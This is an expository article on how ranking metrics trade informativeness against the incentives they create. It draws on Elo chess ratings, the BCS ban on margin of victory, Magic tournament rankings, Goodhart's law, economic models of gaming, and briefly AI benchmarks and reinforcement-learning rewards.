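# The tradeoff between how informative a ranking metric is and the behaviour it rewards

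## What a ranking metric measures and what it rewards

A ranking metric is a number that puts competitors in order, such as sports teams, chess players, scientific journals or AI models. People use it to find out who is stronger and to decide who gets a limited reward, such as a place in a final or a research grant. A metric can work well for the first purpose and badly for the second, because competitors who know that a reward depends on the number will try to raise it.

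In American college football, a team that wins 45–0 has given better evidence of its strength than a team that wins 21–20, since one lucky play could have reversed the closer result. But a ranking that credits the extra points also rewards a coach who is 30 points ahead for keeping the starters on the field to score again. CBS News' *Throw Out The Scores?*, a 2010 Associated Press story, reported a dispute over this in the Bowl Championship Series (BCS), which picked the two teams for the national title game. The BCS had barred its computer rankings from using the margin of victory since 2002. "You're throwing away information," said Jeff Sagarin, a mathematician whose ratings the BCS used. BCS officials did not dispute this, but their executive director, Bill Hancock, replied that the commissioners had decided "the price was too high in terms of sportsmanship".

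Sagarin and Hancock could both be right, because they were talking about different properties. Sagarin was talking about informativeness, which is how well an observer can use a metric to infer or predict the quality it stands for. Hancock meant the incentive, or how those being ranked would benefit from changing their behaviour once a reward depends on the metric.

A statistician can measure how informative a metric is from old results, for example by computing it from the first half of each of ten past seasons and checking how well it predicts the second half. If adding the margin of victory improves the predictions, the margin is informative. This test doesn't measure the incentive the metric creates, because that depends on what competitors do after they learn the rule. Identifying the incentive requires asking what a coach could do to raise the number, what the team would have to give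 up, and whether the team would be better as a result. Training harder can raise a team's margins by making it better, so it isn't gaming, which means raising the metric without improving the quality it stands for.

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, describe a "naive designer" who uses only existing data to estimate how an observable trait is related to the quality of interest, then bases rewards on that estimate. The estimate is correct at first, but it becomes inaccurate once people adjust the trait to get the reward.

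A ranking metric can be informative and also reward good behaviour. Ranking chess players by total wins rewards them for seeking out weak opponents. A ranking that adjusts each win for the strength of the opponent predicts results better and removes most of the benefit of beating weak players. The Elo rating is the best-known way to make this adjustment. A ranking drawn by lottery can't be gamed either, but it carries no information about the players.

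### The Elo rating

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised the rating system for American chess players, and FIDE, the International Chess Federation, adopted it in 1970. Each player has a numerical rating. The difference between two players' ratings is used to predict the result of their game, and afterward each rating changes according to how far the result differed from the prediction.

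The prediction takes the form of an expected score, where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If D is the player's own rating minus the opponent's, the expected score is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

In practice FIDE looks the value up in a printed table, which this formula closely approximates, according to FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*. The update that follows is simple enough to do by hand. The Irish Chess Union sets it out in ICU's *Basic Rating Formulae*:

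$$R_{\text{new}} = R_{\text{old}} + K \times (A - E)$$

Here A is the actual score and K is a constant that limits how far one game can move a rating. In regulations that took effect in March 2024, FIDE (2023) sets K at 40 for newcomers, 20 for most players below 2400, and 10 for anyone whose published rating has ever reached 2400. A large K lets the rating catch up quickly with an improving player, but it also lets a few lucky games change the rating a lot. By FIDE's older rule of thumb, new results replace the old ones in a rating after about 75 games when K = 10, and after about 30 when K = 25.

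Suppose a player rated 2500, with K = 10, meets one rated 2300. The 200-point gap gives the stronger player an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^−0.5), or about 0.76. Draws also contribute to the expected score, so this does not mean a 76 per cent chance of winning. The stronger player's rating changes as follows.

| Result for the 2500 player | A − E | Change (K = 10) | New rating, before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
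| Win | 1 − 0.76 | +2.4 | 2502.4 |
| Draw | 0.5 − 0.76 | −2.6 | 2497.4 |
| Loss | 0 − 0.76 | −7.6 | 2492.4 |

If this player does average 0.76 against such opponents, the gains and losses cancel over many games and the rating stays about the same. If the player has improved, the rating rises until the predictions match the results again. That makes Elo a good measuring instrument, and FIDE describes the system's function as producing "measurement information of the best statistical quality". Tournament organisers and federations can also attach rewards to the rating.

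The incentive during a game is also sound for anyone who wants a high rating, because a win always leaves the player with more points than a draw, and a draw with more than a loss. The incentive problem arises before the game, when the player decides whether to play.

### Three ways a reward can go wrong

A metric may lose its information as people game it. Around 1970, an experiment in Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, used outside contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and tied the contractors' pay to each child's gain on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to specific items on the final test. A high score on such a test is normally reasonable evidence that a child has learned the subject, but in Texarkana it became evidence that a contractor had taught the child the answers.

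Gaming does this kind of damage because competitors differ in how much of it they do. If illicit help had raised every child's score by the same number of marks, their order would not have changed. In Frankel and Kartik's example of websites, what a search engine can observe about a site reflects both its relevance to a query and how easily or eagerly its owner can tune it to rank higher. As more money depends on the ranking, tuning accounts for more of the variation between sites, and relevance becomes harder to infer.

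A metric can also stay informative while rewarding harmful conduct. If every strong football team ran up the score whenever it could, the margin of victory might still separate strong teams from weak ones as well as before, and conceivably better, since strong teams would no longer ease off in the second half. A statistician who checked the ranking against later results would find nothing wrong with it. But running up the score would harm the losing players and the conduct of the sport, neither of which the ranking is meant to measure. The commissioners were worried about this harm, and a more accurate formula would not have addressed it.

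In practice, ranking teams by margin of victory can also lose some information. If only some coaches are willing to run up the score, the margin partly measures that willingness.

Finally, competitors may avoid being measured. The clearest example comes from the trading-card game Magic: The Gathering. Its publisher, Wizards of the Coast, used Elo ratings for tournament players until 2011 and gave out some invitations to national championships by rating. That year, the professional player Brian Kibler wrote in *The Dragonmaster's Lair* that the system's main fault was discouraging players "on the cusp of receiving benefits" from entering events.

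The chess figures above show why that would happen. Suppose an invitation goes to everyone with a rating of at least 2500 on a certain date, and a player stands at 2502 with one game left, against an opponent rated 2302. A win brings the player to 2504.4, which earns the same invitation. A draw means 2499.4 and a loss means 2494.4, and either one forfeits it. On average the game leaves the rating unchanged, so the rating itself is fair to the player. The invitation is what creates the problem, because it depends on a cut-off, and a player just above a cut-off can only lose by playing. The sensible thing to do is stay at home until the date has passed. (A player just below the line has the opposite problem and ought to play as much as possible.)

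*Get In The Game*, a column in the games trade publication ICv2, complained more broadly that the better Magic players became, the less reason they had to play, because a single loss to a lower-ranked opponent could take weeks to recover from. Neither Kibler nor the column counted skipped tournaments, so this testimony from people close to the game does not show how many players stayed away. Still, the arithmetic supports their complaints, and Wizards changed the system.

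Its replacement, Planeswalker Points, was a running total. Major Spoilers' *Wizards of the Coast announce Planeswalker Points* (2011) gave the premise as "Playing is good; winning is even better." Players no longer gained anything by staying home. But a total that grows with every event measures stamina and free time as well as skill, so a middling player who enters every event can overtake a better one who enters few. Wizards accepted a less informative metric to get people playing again. It discontinued the points in May 2020, according to MTG Wiki's *Planeswalker Points*.

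### Benchmarks and rewards in AI

Two kinds of metric in artificial intelligence raise the same questions. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. One might consist of several hundred programming problems, with the share that a model solves as its score. Developers advertise good scores and customers compare them, so a research benchmark easily becomes worth money. A developer can game it by training the model on the test items, much as the Texarkana contractors gamed their test.

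In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a number, the reward, that depends on how they turned out. Training then adjusts the program to make actions that led to high reward more likely. The designer intends the reward to measure success at a task, but training increases whatever the reward actually measures, whether or not the program understands how the reward is calculated or wants anything.

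### Goodhart, Campbell and Kerr

The best-known versions of the general idea date from the 1970s. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, updated a 1975 catalogue of organisations that reward behaviour they are trying to discourage, such as universities that hope for good teaching but reward publications. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart also told a conference in Sydney that any observed regularity in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Central banks had been targeting whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily, and the relationship had then broken down worst for the measures they chose. In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart recalls the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached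 a similar law by studying social programmes, including one in Texarkana. In the version quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), the more a social indicator is used in decisions, the more prone it is to corruption and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes" it should monitor.

Most people now encounter the idea in a later version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from Strathern (1997), *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on the auditing of British universities. The sentence describes Texarkana accurately. It fits football poorly, because the measure there can remain good while the reward does damage, which is closer to the second half of Campbell's law. It also fits Magic poorly, because Elo could still be a sound way to rate the people who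 turned up. The problem was that some players had reason not to turn up. Kerr's title describes that case better, since Wizards hoped people would play but rewarded them for staying away.

The slogan also covers cases where nobody has responded to an incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they distinguish four mechanisms. Only the "adversarial" mechanism involves other people with their own goals. In the "extremal" kind, selection pushes the proxy to values so unusual that the old relationship fails, and in the "causal" kind, the regulator's intervention breaks the relationship.

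The remaining mechanism, "regressional", is purely statistical. If a team's score is its true quality plus luck, and both follow bell curves and vary equally across teams, then the best estimate is that a team scoring 20 points above average is only 10 points above average in quality. It will probably score lower next season, even though the coach has done nothing wrong. Anyone who picks the top scorers on an imperfect metric is selecting partly for luck, and no change in the reward can prevent this.

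These distinctions affect the choice of remedy. If gaming is making a metric less informative, the ranker can look for one that is harder to fake. The ranker can also underweight the data, deliberately letting a decision depend on it less than its predictive value would justify. Frankel and Kartik prove that this makes decisions more accurate in their model. The football commissioners ignored the margin for a different reason. They expected the ranking to be less accurate, but accepted that in order to influence how teams would play.

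## Economic models of accuracy and incentives

Underweighting a metric would be a statistical mistake if the data were fixed, but it may not be when people generate the data knowing how someone will use them. Frankel and Kartik analyse this second case with a model that has a single metric and requires only ordinary algebra.

### Why a designer should rely on the data less

Each agent in the model has a natural quality, η, and a gaming ability, γ. The designer can see neither. The designer sees only a metric, x, and uses it to set an allocation, y, such as the size of a scholarship. Every agent wants a larger y. The designer wants y to match η, and counts the average of (y − η)² as the loss. The rule is a straight line:

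$$y = \beta x + \beta_0$$

The weight β sets how strongly the allocation responds to the metric. Agents know the rule, so they inflate x:

$$x = \eta + m\beta\gamma$$

Here m is how easy the metric is to manipulate in general, while γ varies from one agent to the next. To derive the formula, suppose that inflating x by an amount d reduces an agent's payoff by d²/(2mγ). One more unit of inflation then adds β to the payoff and subtracts d/(mγ), so the agent stops at d = mβγ, which doubles when the weight β on the metric doubles.

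Take m = 1, and let η and γ be independent, each with a variance of 1. The designer can choose β₀ to cancel out the average amount of gaming, so only the differences between agents matter. Apart from constants, the error y − η is β²γ − (1 − β)η, and the loss is

$$L(\beta) = (1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4$$

The (1 − β)² term is the loss from responding too little to real differences in quality, and the β⁴ term is the loss from rewarding differences in gaming.

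The naive designer estimates β as 1 because the data come from before the rule, when x equalled η. Once the rule takes effect, the loss is 1.00, the same as if the designer ignored x and gave everyone the average allocation. The metric is still informative, since half of its variation comes from quality, but the loss is this high because the designer treats all of the variation as quality.

Suppose the designer notices this and runs a new regression of η on x. When agents are responding to a weight β, the slope of that regression is 1/(1 + β²), so the new estimate is 0.5. Agents then game less, so the data improve and the next estimate is 0.8. The following two estimates are 0.61 and 0.73, and the sequence settles at about 0.68, the fixed point where the regression produces the same weight that agents were responding to. The loss there is about 0.318.

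A designer who can commit to a weight in advance does even better. Minimising the loss directly gives β ≈ 0.59 and a loss of about 0.289.

| Rule | β | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total loss | Regression slope on the resulting data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the data | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Naive | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Fixed point | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 | 0.68 |
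| Committed optimum | 0.59 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 | 0.74 |

Information loss is the error that would remain if the designer made the best linear use of the data. Misallocation loss is the additional error from using the data differently.

Misallocation loss is zero at the fixed point, its minimum, which is why a designer should set β slightly lower. The loss curve is flat at its minimum, so a small cut in β adds almost nothing to misallocation loss, while information loss falls at a steady rate. Cutting β by 0.01 lowers information loss by 0.0064 and adds only 0.0004 of misallocation loss. Cutting it by 0.02 doubles the gain, to about 0.0128, but roughly quadruples the added misallocation loss, to 0.0015. Economists call this a first-order gain for a second-order loss. The added loss catches up with the gain at β = 0.59.

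Sticking to 0.59 is hard because a regression on the data this rule produces gives a slope of about 0.74. Any analyst who checks the rule against results will report that it underuses the metric, and will be right about those data. But if the designer moved to 0.74 and agents adjusted, the loss would rise to about 0.37, which is higher than at the fixed point.

Frankel and Kartik therefore recommend the optimum to designers with market power, such as a dominant search engine. One college among many would put itself at a disadvantage by underusing test scores, so competition pushes every college towards the fixed point. A sport's governing body is usually more like the search engine, since no rival ranking decides who qualifies for its championship.

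The cut is also fairly modest. When quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the optimal weight is at least about 79 per cent of the fixed-point weight, however easy the metric is to manipulate. The fixed-point weight itself shrinks towards zero as manipulation gets easier. A designer who has already re-estimated the rule on gamed data has therefore made most of the correction.

When a ranking uses a single metric, any positive weight β puts agents in the same order, so a ranker who gives places to the top scorers can't underweight the metric by shrinking β. The ranker has to shrink the rewards instead, so that finishing one place higher matters less. The National Basketball Association did something like this when it flattened the odds in its draft lottery, which favours losing teams.

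### When gaming costs no information

As with the Texarkana test scores, gaming makes x less informative in this example only because agents differ in how much they game. If γ were the same for everyone, the designer could subtract a known constant from x and decide with perfect accuracy, though agents would still waste effort.

Gaming can also be harmless to accuracy when agents differ, provided that only their quality affects how much they game. In the economist Michael Spence's classic account of signalling, people of higher quality find it easier to raise the metric. If stronger students find test preparation easier, and nothing else affects how much they prepare, each level of ability ends up with its own score, and a college can infer ability from the score. Frankel and Kartik point out that commitment can't improve accuracy in this case. Their argument for underweighting applies only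 when some students prepare more for reasons unrelated to ability, such as having parents who can pay for a tutor.

Decisions to accept or reject people follow a similar pattern. An earlier result showed that when everyone has the same manipulation costs, a decision-maker can, under certain conditions, anticipate the gaming and get arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) considers two groups, one with lower costs than the other, judged by a single published rule. The decision-maker's best rule then accepts some unqualified members of the lower-cost group and rejects some qualified members of the higher-cost group, even if the decision-maker knows both groups' costs exactly. Subsidising the higher-cost group can reduce these errors, but it sometimes leaves both groups worse off.

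Frankel and Kartik's result can also reverse. Their designer wants to know η and treats γ as a nuisance, but a college might reasonably think that skill at preparing for a test predicts later success. In the version of the model with m = 1 and no correlation between the two traits, the best weight is above the fixed point once gaming ability makes up more than about 38 per cent of what the designer wants to match. The result can also reverse if the effort itself is valuable. A designer who takes into account the burden of gaming on the agents should cut the weight further than accuracy alone would justify.

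The correlation between the traits matters too. On a shopping site, sellers who buy fake reviews may also tend to cut corners on their products. Gaming then narrows the visible gap between good and bad sellers, and if manipulation is mild enough, the designer should widen it again with a weight above the naive 1. The optimal weight is still lower than any positive fixed point, so "use the data less" means giving them less weight than the gamed data would support, which can still be more than a naive designer would give them.

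### Metrics with several ingredients

Most rankings combine several measurements, and some are easier to fake than others. A credit score depends partly on how much of their available credit a borrower uses. Borrowers can lower that figure by spreading their spending over several cards, which doesn't make them any less likely to default. A long credit history is much harder to fake.

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) gives each feature its own natural level and its own gaming ability. An intermediary, such as the credit-scoring company FICO, combines the features into a score, and a lender sees only the score. The lender can't commit to a decision rule, so it always acts on its best guess. Hiding the features behind a score prevents the lender from giving each one its full regression weight and ending up at the fixed point, as it would if it saw them separately.

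The intermediary can't shrink every weight, because the lender would notice that the scores were too bunched together and scale them back up. So the best score underweights some features and overweights others, which keeps it right on average. If the features' natural errors are independent, the score most underweights the features that people differ most in their ability to distort. It also underweights naturally precise features more, because precise features earn heavy weights, which give people more reason to distort them.

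Ball's equations show how much this can matter when two features are equally precise but the standard deviation of gaming ability is twice as large on the second as on the first.

| Arrangement | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.395 |
| Lender sees both features (fixed point) | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.377 |
| Lender sees only the best score | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.376 |
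| Lender can commit to a rule | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.375 |

Even without gaming, the loss would be 0.333, because neither feature is a perfect predictor. In this example, re-estimating the weights on gamed data recovers most of the loss that can be recovered, and strategic weighting adds very little. The gaps would differ with other numbers, but the example suggests that strategic weighting may offer little when the weights can simply be re-estimated.

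If there is only one feature, hiding it behind a linear score achieves nothing, because the lender can work out the feature from the score. Ball assumes that gaming ability is unrelated to quality and considers only linear rules. Some nonlinear rules do better when gaming ability varies widely enough, but Ball regards the ones in the paper as unrealistic.

Ball leaves open whether a ranker could get the same benefit by keeping the formula secret. Secrecy could reduce gaming by all competitors, but if they form different beliefs about the formula, they will game it to different degrees, which is what makes the score less accurate.

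### Effort that raises the metric but not the value

The designers in these models mainly want accurate decisions, but employers and sports leagues also care about what people do to raise the number. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Sloof and van Praag, 2014) summarizes a measure with little distortion as one where the effect of effort on measured performance is aligned with its effect on the firm's objective. Risk is the noise in the measure, which makes an employee's pay depend partly on luck. A measure's past correlation with value is not enough to determine how distorted it is.

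Sloof and van Praag use the example of a company that pays its sales staff for client satisfaction. Satisfied clients may be good evidence of a good salesperson, but the easiest way to satisfy a client is to sell at a low price. A measure can therefore correlate well with performance and still distort behaviour when staff are paid for it.

Suppose that salespeople's talent varies with a standard deviation of 10, and that before the company pays any bonus, each salesperson's value to the company equals their talent. The satisfaction score equals talent plus random noise with a standard deviation of 3. The correlation between the score and value is then 0.96, which most personnel departments would consider very good.

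Now the company pays a bonus of 1 for each point of satisfaction. Salespeople can spend extra hours on service or on arranging discounts. Each hour of service adds 1 to the salesperson's value to the company and 1 to the satisfaction score. Each hour of arranging discounts subtracts 1 from value and adds 2 to the score. If the effort of h hours of either activity is equivalent to losing h²/2 of the bonus, each salesperson will put in one extra hour of service and two of arranging discounts. This raises every score by 5 but lowers every salesperson's value to the company by 1.

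The bonus could instead reward repeat orders, which depend on talent, service and a great deal of luck. With noise of 20 instead of 3, this measure's correlation with value is only 0.45. But if an hour of service adds 1 to the measure and discounting adds nothing, the same bonus produces an hour of service, no discounting and a gain of 1 in value.

| Measure | Correlation with value before the bonus | Extra service (hours) | Extra discounting (hours) | Change in value |
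|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client satisfaction | 0.96 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Repeat orders | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Baker's approach can be shown geometrically, with the effects of service and discounting on value drawn as the arrow (1, −1) and their effects on satisfaction as the arrow (1, 2). The cosine of the angle between the arrows is 1 when a measure directs effort in exactly the right direction. Here it is about −0.32, so the satisfaction measure directs effort the wrong way, and no positive bonus on it can help the company. The drawback of the repeat-order measure is risk, Baker's other property. Employees who dislike uncertain pay will want compensation for a bonus that depends so much on luck.

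The correlation between satisfaction and value is still 0.96 after the bonus, because everyone discounts by the same amount. Sloof and van Praag test for distortion by checking whether the correlation between a measure and value falls once pay depends on the measure. A fall is evidence of distortion, but this case shows that a measure can be distorted without one.

Sloof and van Praag applied the test to US companies that began paying executives by Economic Value Added, a version of profit that subtracts the cost of the capital a company uses. They compared these companies with similar ones that hadn't adopted the measure, because a company might adopt a measure when its correlation with value happened to be unusually high, and the correlation would then fall by itself. They concluded that the measure was distorted and that executives gamed it, but added that it might still be less distorted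 than the alternatives.

Sometimes the best weight to put on a metric is zero. The model in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and employees who respond strongly to incentives. Frankel and Kartik's designer would never set the weight to zero, because a designer interested only in accuracy always gains something from an informative metric. The football commissioners who dropped the margin of victory were closer to the employer's position.

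### When cleaning up a metric backfires

*Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank* (Gans and Kominers, 2026) shows that removing only some of the gameable part of a metric can increase gaming when scores set prices, such as wages or loan terms. When a ranking fills a fixed number of places, removing any of that part always reduces average gaming in the paper's model.

Buyers trust a metric more when it is less affected by things other than quality. In a simple example, a score equals quality plus *a* times showmanship. Quality and natural showmanship are independent, each with a variance of 1, and anyone can increase their showmanship with effort. Employers pay people their estimated quality, so they weight the score by its regression coefficient, 1/(1 + *a*²). An extra unit of showmanship raises the score by *a*, and therefore pay by *a*/(1 + *a*²).

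If the score instead decides who gets a fixed number of places, how much employers trust it no longer matters, because only the order counts. The incentive for showmanship then depends on how far one unit of it moves someone relative to the spread of scores, which is a/√(1 + a²).

| Showmanship in the score (a) | Employers' weight on the score | Return to gaming when scores set pay | Return to gaming when rank fills places (relative units) |
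|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Cutting a from 3 to 1 makes the score much more informative, but it also raises the return to gaming from 0.30 to 0.50, because employers' trust in the score grows fivefold while the gameable part shrinks by only two-thirds. Below a = 1, where showmanship accounts for less of the variation than quality does, cutting a further reduces gaming. In the last column, the return falls from top to bottom.

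Invitations to a chess tournament and places in a football final work like the last column, so whoever runs the ranking can make it more accurate without this worry. The worry remains for income that depends on the number itself, such as appearance fees, which many competitors also earn.

Gans and Kominers find that gaming can improve the sorting of people into positions under some prize structures. In those cases, a metric free of gaming can sort people less well than an imperfect one.

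## Margin of victory in American college football and basketball

Between 1998 and 2001, a lopsided score could help a college football team reach the national title game. The Bowl Championship Series (BCS) chose the game's two teams using a formula that combined polls of journalists and coaches, each team's record, the strength of its schedule and a set of computer ratings. In 2001, four of the eight computer ratings included margin of victory.

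The BCS removed margin of victory from its ranking formula on 25 June 2002. *BCS Makes a Few Tweaks to Its Formula* (Rosenblatt, 2002) described the change as a way to stop teams running up scores to improve their standing. Mike Tranghese, the BCS coordinator that year, said the coaches and athletic directors "didn't want" margin of victory in the formula either.

Sportsmanship may not have been the only motive for dropping margin of victory. Both polls ranked Oregon second at the end of the 2001 season, but Oregon finished fourth in the BCS standings, and Nebraska played Miami for the title. The four computer rankings that ignored margins placed Oregon second or third, while the four that used them placed it between sixth and eighth because, as Tranghese recalled, Oregon had won about half a dozen games by less than a touchdown. According to CBS Sports' *Sagarin changes formula, finally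 removes margin of victory*, the Oregon result got the officials' attention. Dropping the margin brought the computer rankings closer to the polls and removed a reason to run up the score.

Two of the programmers, Herman Matthews and David Rothman, left the BCS rather than change their ratings. Sagarin stayed and supplied a separate version based only on wins and losses. The BCS never checked that the programmers had complied. Eleven years later Sagarin relabelled some columns on his site, and the CBS Sports writer suspected that the official version had used scores all along. Sagarin denied it, but his formula was secret, so nobody outside could check.

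### What the computers lost

Sagarin and Kenneth Massey, another BCS programmer, kept publishing ratings that took scores into account. In one week of the 2010 season, CBS News compared those ratings with the versions the two men sent to the BCS.

| Team | Sagarin, without scores | Sagarin, with scores | Sagarin, combined | Massey, without scores | Massey, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auburn | 1 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
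| Boise State | 13 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 3 |

Auburn had won several close games against a strong schedule, while Boise State played in a weaker conference and usually won easily. Sagarin complained that in a ranking system that didn't use scores, a team with Boise State's schedule "can't escape past a certain point, even if you're undefeated".

To see why, suppose a game's margin equals the gap in strength between the two teams plus luck, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 14 points. A 28-point favourite then wins about 98 per cent of the time, so an analyst learns very little from the win but still learns a good deal from its size. The next table gives the percentage of the margin's information about the gap in strength that remains when the analyst sees less than the full margin. At 50 per cent, the analyst would need two games to learn as much as from one full margin.

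| Expected margin | Win or loss only | Margin capped at 7 | Margin capped at 21 | Full margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (even match) | 64% | 83% | 98% | 100% |
| 14 points | 44% | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| 28 points | 13% | 28% | 66% | 100% |

For an even match, the result alone retains almost two-thirds of the information in the score, but for a 28-point mismatch it retains about an eighth. Removing scores therefore discards the largest share of information in mismatches, which make up most of the games a strong team in a weak conference plays. The model somewhat overstates how informative large margins are, since reserves often play the last part of a one-sided game and their scoring is weaker evidence of the team's strength.

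In *Ranking rankings*, Barrow, Drayer and colleagues (2013) compared two versions of eight ranking methods, one using only wins and losses and the other using score differences. They tested them on 56 seasons of college football, 22 of college basketball, 32 of professional basketball and 112 of professional baseball. They split each season's games into 20 parts and predicted each part from the other 19. In both college sports, the versions that used score differences usually predicted games better. In college football, two methods, least squares and the random walker, were significantly more accurate than the rest.

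Ignoring scores is especially harmful in college football because teams play so few games. Feldman (2026), in *The Science and Mythology of Sports Rankings*, counts 136 teams in the top division, each playing 12 or 13 games, with about 40 per cent of games between teams from different conferences. Much of the ranking therefore depends on indirect comparisons, and one lucky result can affect many of them.

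Barrow and colleagues measured how informative margins were, though, not how informative they would remain if teams were rewarded for them. The BCS counted margins in only four seasons, so nearly all their football data come from years when no BCS computer rewarded a big win. A designer who used those data to decide how heavily a new formula should weight the margin would make the mistake of assuming that margins stay just as informative once the formula rewards them.

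*College Football Rankings* (Martinich, 2002) tested the ten ranking schemes the BCS used in 1999 and 2000. Almost all were equally accurate, and only the *Seattle Times* computer ranking was clearly worse. Martinich nevertheless warned that banning margin of victory could do more harm than good and make the BCS less likely to pick the best teams. The similar accuracy doesn't contradict this warning, because two seasons, compared with the 56 that Barrow and colleagues had, are too few to separate schemes that differ modestly.

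### Capping the margin

The BCS had already tried a compromise for the 2001 season, when it told programmers either to ignore scores or to count no margin above 21 points. The Deseret News article *Kings of the computer rankings* (2001) reported that Peter Wolfe, whose ratings joined the BCS that year, used the 21-point cap.

A cap on the margin of victory removes the reward for scoring more once the lead reaches the cap. In the model above, when one team is a 14-point favourite, a margin capped at 21 points keeps 92 per cent of the information, while the win or loss alone keeps 44 per cent. Feldman writes that a low cap pushes the ranking towards a plain win-loss system, while a high one adds little predictive value and encourages bad sportsmanship. The right cap also depends on the sport, since the average winning margin is 19 points in top-division college football and two goals in men's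 ice hockey.

Truncation and censoring are two ways to cap the margin of victory, and they treat strong teams differently. Suppose the cap is 21 points and a 38-point favourite wins 45–0. Truncation records the margin as 21, so an ordinary least-squares rating treats the favourite as having fallen 17 points short of expectations and lowers its rating. Censoring records only that the margin was at least 21, which is consistent with the expected 38. *Assessing Methods for College Football Rankings* (Gill and Keating, 2009) compared the predictive performance of football rankings on data from 1930 to 2007, and included both kinds of adjustment, among them a method by the statistician David Harville.

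Truncation gives a strong team a reason to avoid weak opponents, because playing them can only lower its rating. Censoring removes this incentive. Under either method, a team leading by 17 with a minute left can still gain from another score, but a team leading by 24 cannot.

A censored cap looks better than the ban if only information and late-game conduct matter. It would have kept much of what Sagarin wanted while removing the reward for the most humiliating scores. But it would have been harder to explain to the public, and the computer rankings would probably still have differed from the voters' over a team like Oregon.

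### Whether big wins paid

The commissioners assumed that teams were running up scores, or would, to rise in the rankings. Computer rankings made up only a quarter of the BCS formula in 2002, so the incentive to run up scores depended largely on whether poll voters also rewarded big wins.

Logan (2010), in *Econometric tests of American college football's conventional wisdom*, tested this with the Associated Press (AP) poll of journalists and more than 6,000 games played by 25 prominent teams from 1980 to 2004. Each voter gives 25 points to the team ranked first, 24 to the second, and so on. Logan related the features of each game to the change in the team's points in the next poll, counting a win by more than 17 points as a blowout.

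In the main model, a blowout win earned about 9 more poll points than an ordinary win, a difference Logan could not distinguish from chance. With an average of 65 voters, that is roughly one voter in seven moving the team up one place. A team lost about 50 more points for a blowout defeat than for an ordinary one. Logan concluded that a large margin brought the winner negligible benefit and mattered only for the loser.

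That conclusion is a little too strong for Logan's own results. Some teams may be permanently overrated, and voters may behave differently in some years. When Logan allowed for differences between teams and between seasons, the gain from a blowout win rose to about 16 points. Adding a separate baseline for each team in each season raised the gain to 26 points, which was clearly distinguishable from chance. This is arguably the fairer comparison, because it sets a team's blowouts against its closer wins in the same year.

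Twenty-six points is still small compared with the effect of winning or losing, which moved a team about three places on every ballot. But rewards in college football depend on cut-offs. Logan notes that 32 points separated fourth place from fifth in the last regular poll of 2006, and that a BCS bowl game paid more than $15 million while the next largest bowl paid less than $5 million. A gain of 26 points would be valuable to a team just below a cut-off.

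Coaches believed that margins counted. Logan cites press interviews from 2002 and 2007, after the computer rankings had stopped using margins, in which coaches said they still had to think about how a win would look to voters. In 2010 the Oklahoma coach, Bob Stoops, admitted that because of the polls he had tried to hold down the score at the end of a loss to Missouri. If Logan is right about defeats, Stoops was right about the voters. This also isn't the behaviour the commissioners feared, since a losing team that plays hard to the end harms nobody.

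Logan measured how voters responded to scores but not how often teams ran them up, so evidence on the winners' behaviour is missing. About half the wins in the data were by more than 17 points, but a strong team can win by that much with its reserves on the field. A proper test would be whether title contenders kept their starters on for longer in games already decided between 1998 and 2001 than afterwards, compared with teams that had no chance of a title.

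The commissioners excluded margin of victory to discourage teams from running up the score, though nobody had measured this behaviour. Barrow and colleagues could measure the information lost. The ban could still have been the right decision, because the commissioners had heard from the coaches and a formula that openly rewarded blowouts might have made them more common. But its effect was limited because voters could still consider the score, and by 2010 the polls made up two-thirds of a team's BCS average. Hancock, the BCS executive director, said he had never seen the missing margins change the final standings. If so, the ban barely reduced the rankings' accuracy, but it can't have removed much of an incentive to run up the score either.

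### Basketball puts the scores back

College basketball, by contrast, began using scores in its ranking metric. For more than three decades the committee that picks teams for the men's national tournament had relied on the Rating Percentage Index (RPI), which uses wins, losses and opponents' records and ignores scores. In 2018 the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which runs the tournament, replaced it with the NCAA Evaluation Tool (NET).

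CBS Sports' *The NCAA ending the RPI in favor of the 'NET'* listed the five components of the first NET: an index that rewarded teams for beating good opponents, two versions of winning percentage, scoring margin and efficiency. The NCAA capped the scoring margin at 10 points "to prevent rankings from encouraging unsportsmanlike play", as quoted in CBS Sports' *The NCAA Tournament committee will select and seed teams*.

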